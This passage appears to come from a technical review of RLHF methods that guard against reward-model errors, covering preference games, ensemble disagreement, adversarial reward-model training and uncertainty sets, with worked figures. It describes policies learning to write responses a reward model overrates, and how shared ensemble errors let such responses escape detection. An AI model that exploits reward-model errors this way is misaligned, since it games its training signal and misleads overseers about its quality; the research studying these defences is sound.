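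Neither player gains by writing a response that P̂ prefers, so neither has a special incentive to produce responses that P̂ overrates. The Leader is meant to keep the Follower from specializing. A Follower trained against a frozen Leader did worse on an instruction-following benchmark. With KL penalties on both players, the game has a unique equilibrium, and the tabular algorithm converges to it at an exponential rate.

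A language model again served as the oracle in place of people. A comparison counted as a candidate if the ensemble's five models disagreed on it more than on 90 percent of the comparisons that the untrained policies produced. Training raised the share of candidates from 10 to 33.7 percent. The share of all generated comparisons that were both candidates and judged differently by the ensemble and the oracle rose from 4.4 to 9.6 percent.

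That gain is per generated comparison, but people's time goes into labelling. Among the trained policies' candidates, 29.7 percent contradicted the oracle, compared with 34.3 percent of all the untrained policies' comparisons. On these figures, a team that labelled random comparisons from the untrained policies would have found slightly more reversals per label, although some would be near-ties that matter little. Formenti and colleagues acknowledge the higher overall rate, but they did not test whether new labels on the candidates improve the preference models.

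Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, carried out the retraining for reward models, without a preference game. They trained an attacking policy to write responses that a target reward model scored highly and a second reward model scored poorly. They added about 1,000 of these responses to the data, each labeled worse than an ordinary response, and retrained the reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack stopped working. RLHF with the new reward models ran for three times as many steps before reward hacking appeared.

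No person labels the added pairs. The method instead assumes that a response is bad if the models disagree strongly about it, and an experiment with a known gold reward gives this assumption some support. Disagreement had almost no correlation with quality on ordinary responses (−0.05) but a strong negative correlation on the attacker's responses (−0.70). Many of the attacker's responses were plainly defective, with no punctuation or with random text in the middle. The method could still label an unusual response that people would like as the loser.

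### Whether the set contains people's preferences

The bound P\*(π ≻ π′) ≥ V requires P\* to be in U. If the closest model in U differs from P\* by at most η on any pair, the guarantee falls to V − η, by the same argument that extended the ordinary guarantee to P\*. In their three-response experiment, Gupta and colleagues were able to make U just wide enough to include the true preferences because they had chosen those preferences themselves. A developer doesn't know the true preferences, so they can't check whether U includes them.

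A label-based set accounts for having few labels, but not for labels that are consistently wrong. With 1,000 labels from the hurried raters described earlier, the plausible rate at which A, the confident mistake, beats B is roughly 71 to 79 percent, while readers who check the claims choose A 30 percent of the time. More labels would narrow the range around the wrong value. PRPO is also limited because its adversary can choose only Bradley-Terry models, which cannot match cyclic preferences.

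Ensembles similarly miss errors that their members share. If five models give h win probabilities of 94, 95, 95, 95 and 96 percent against g, the variance is 0.00004, far below the typical value of 0.0024 for the untrained policies in the Stackelberg experiment. The Follower then has no incentive to write h, even if people always reject it. Shared errors were common in that experiment, where only about 13 percent of the untrained policies' reversals (4.4 out of 34.3) passed the disagreement threshold. The attack by Bukharin and colleagues has the same limit, because a response that both reward models overrate earns the attacker little.

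### The cost of a set that is too wide

Widening U makes it more likely to contain P\*, but it also makes the policy give up real improvements. Suppose P̂ correctly gives a new answer b a 60 percent chance of beating a familiar answer g, and U contains every model within w of that prediction. With only these two responses, the pessimistic policy is easy to compute.

| w | Share of b | Guaranteed win rate V | True win rate against g |
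|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or less | 100% | 50% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 75% | 42.5% | 57.5% |
| 0.4 | 62.5% | 31% | 56% |
| Any prediction allowed | 50% | 25% | 55% |

If the labels cover only g and the opponent must answer g, the policy abandons b once w exceeds 0.1 and never improves on the familiar answer.

The tests of Robust Nash Alignment show the same drawback. The policy trained at a radius of 0.4 had a worse worst-case result than the fixed-P̂ baseline on all 60 invented prompts when the evaluation radius was 0.05, and on three-quarters of them when it was 0.1. In the reranking test, the smallest training radii did best, and Ahmed and colleagues conclude that larger ones gave no benefit there. They suggest that experts choose the radius or that developers derive it from the number of labels.

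### When new labels change the referee

Each of these equilibria depends on a preference model P̂ fitted to one set of labels. When people label new comparisons, developers refit P̂, and the old equilibrium policy may be far from the new one. If new labels lower P̂(h ≻ g) from 95 to 5 percent, the exploitability of always answering h rises from 0 to 0.45. The convergence bounds apply only within a single game, so they do not limit this increase. Developers have to resume training after each round of labels and recompute exploitability with the refitted P̂.

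P3O changes the preference model P at every step without any new labels. Each change is a worst-case guess for the current policy, so the final P is a poor replacement for P̂ when developers evaluate the policy or fit the next model.

The search for errors also has to start again after each refit, because the five models will then disagree about different responses. Formenti and colleagues name repeated rounds of search, annotation and refitting as the next step for their method.
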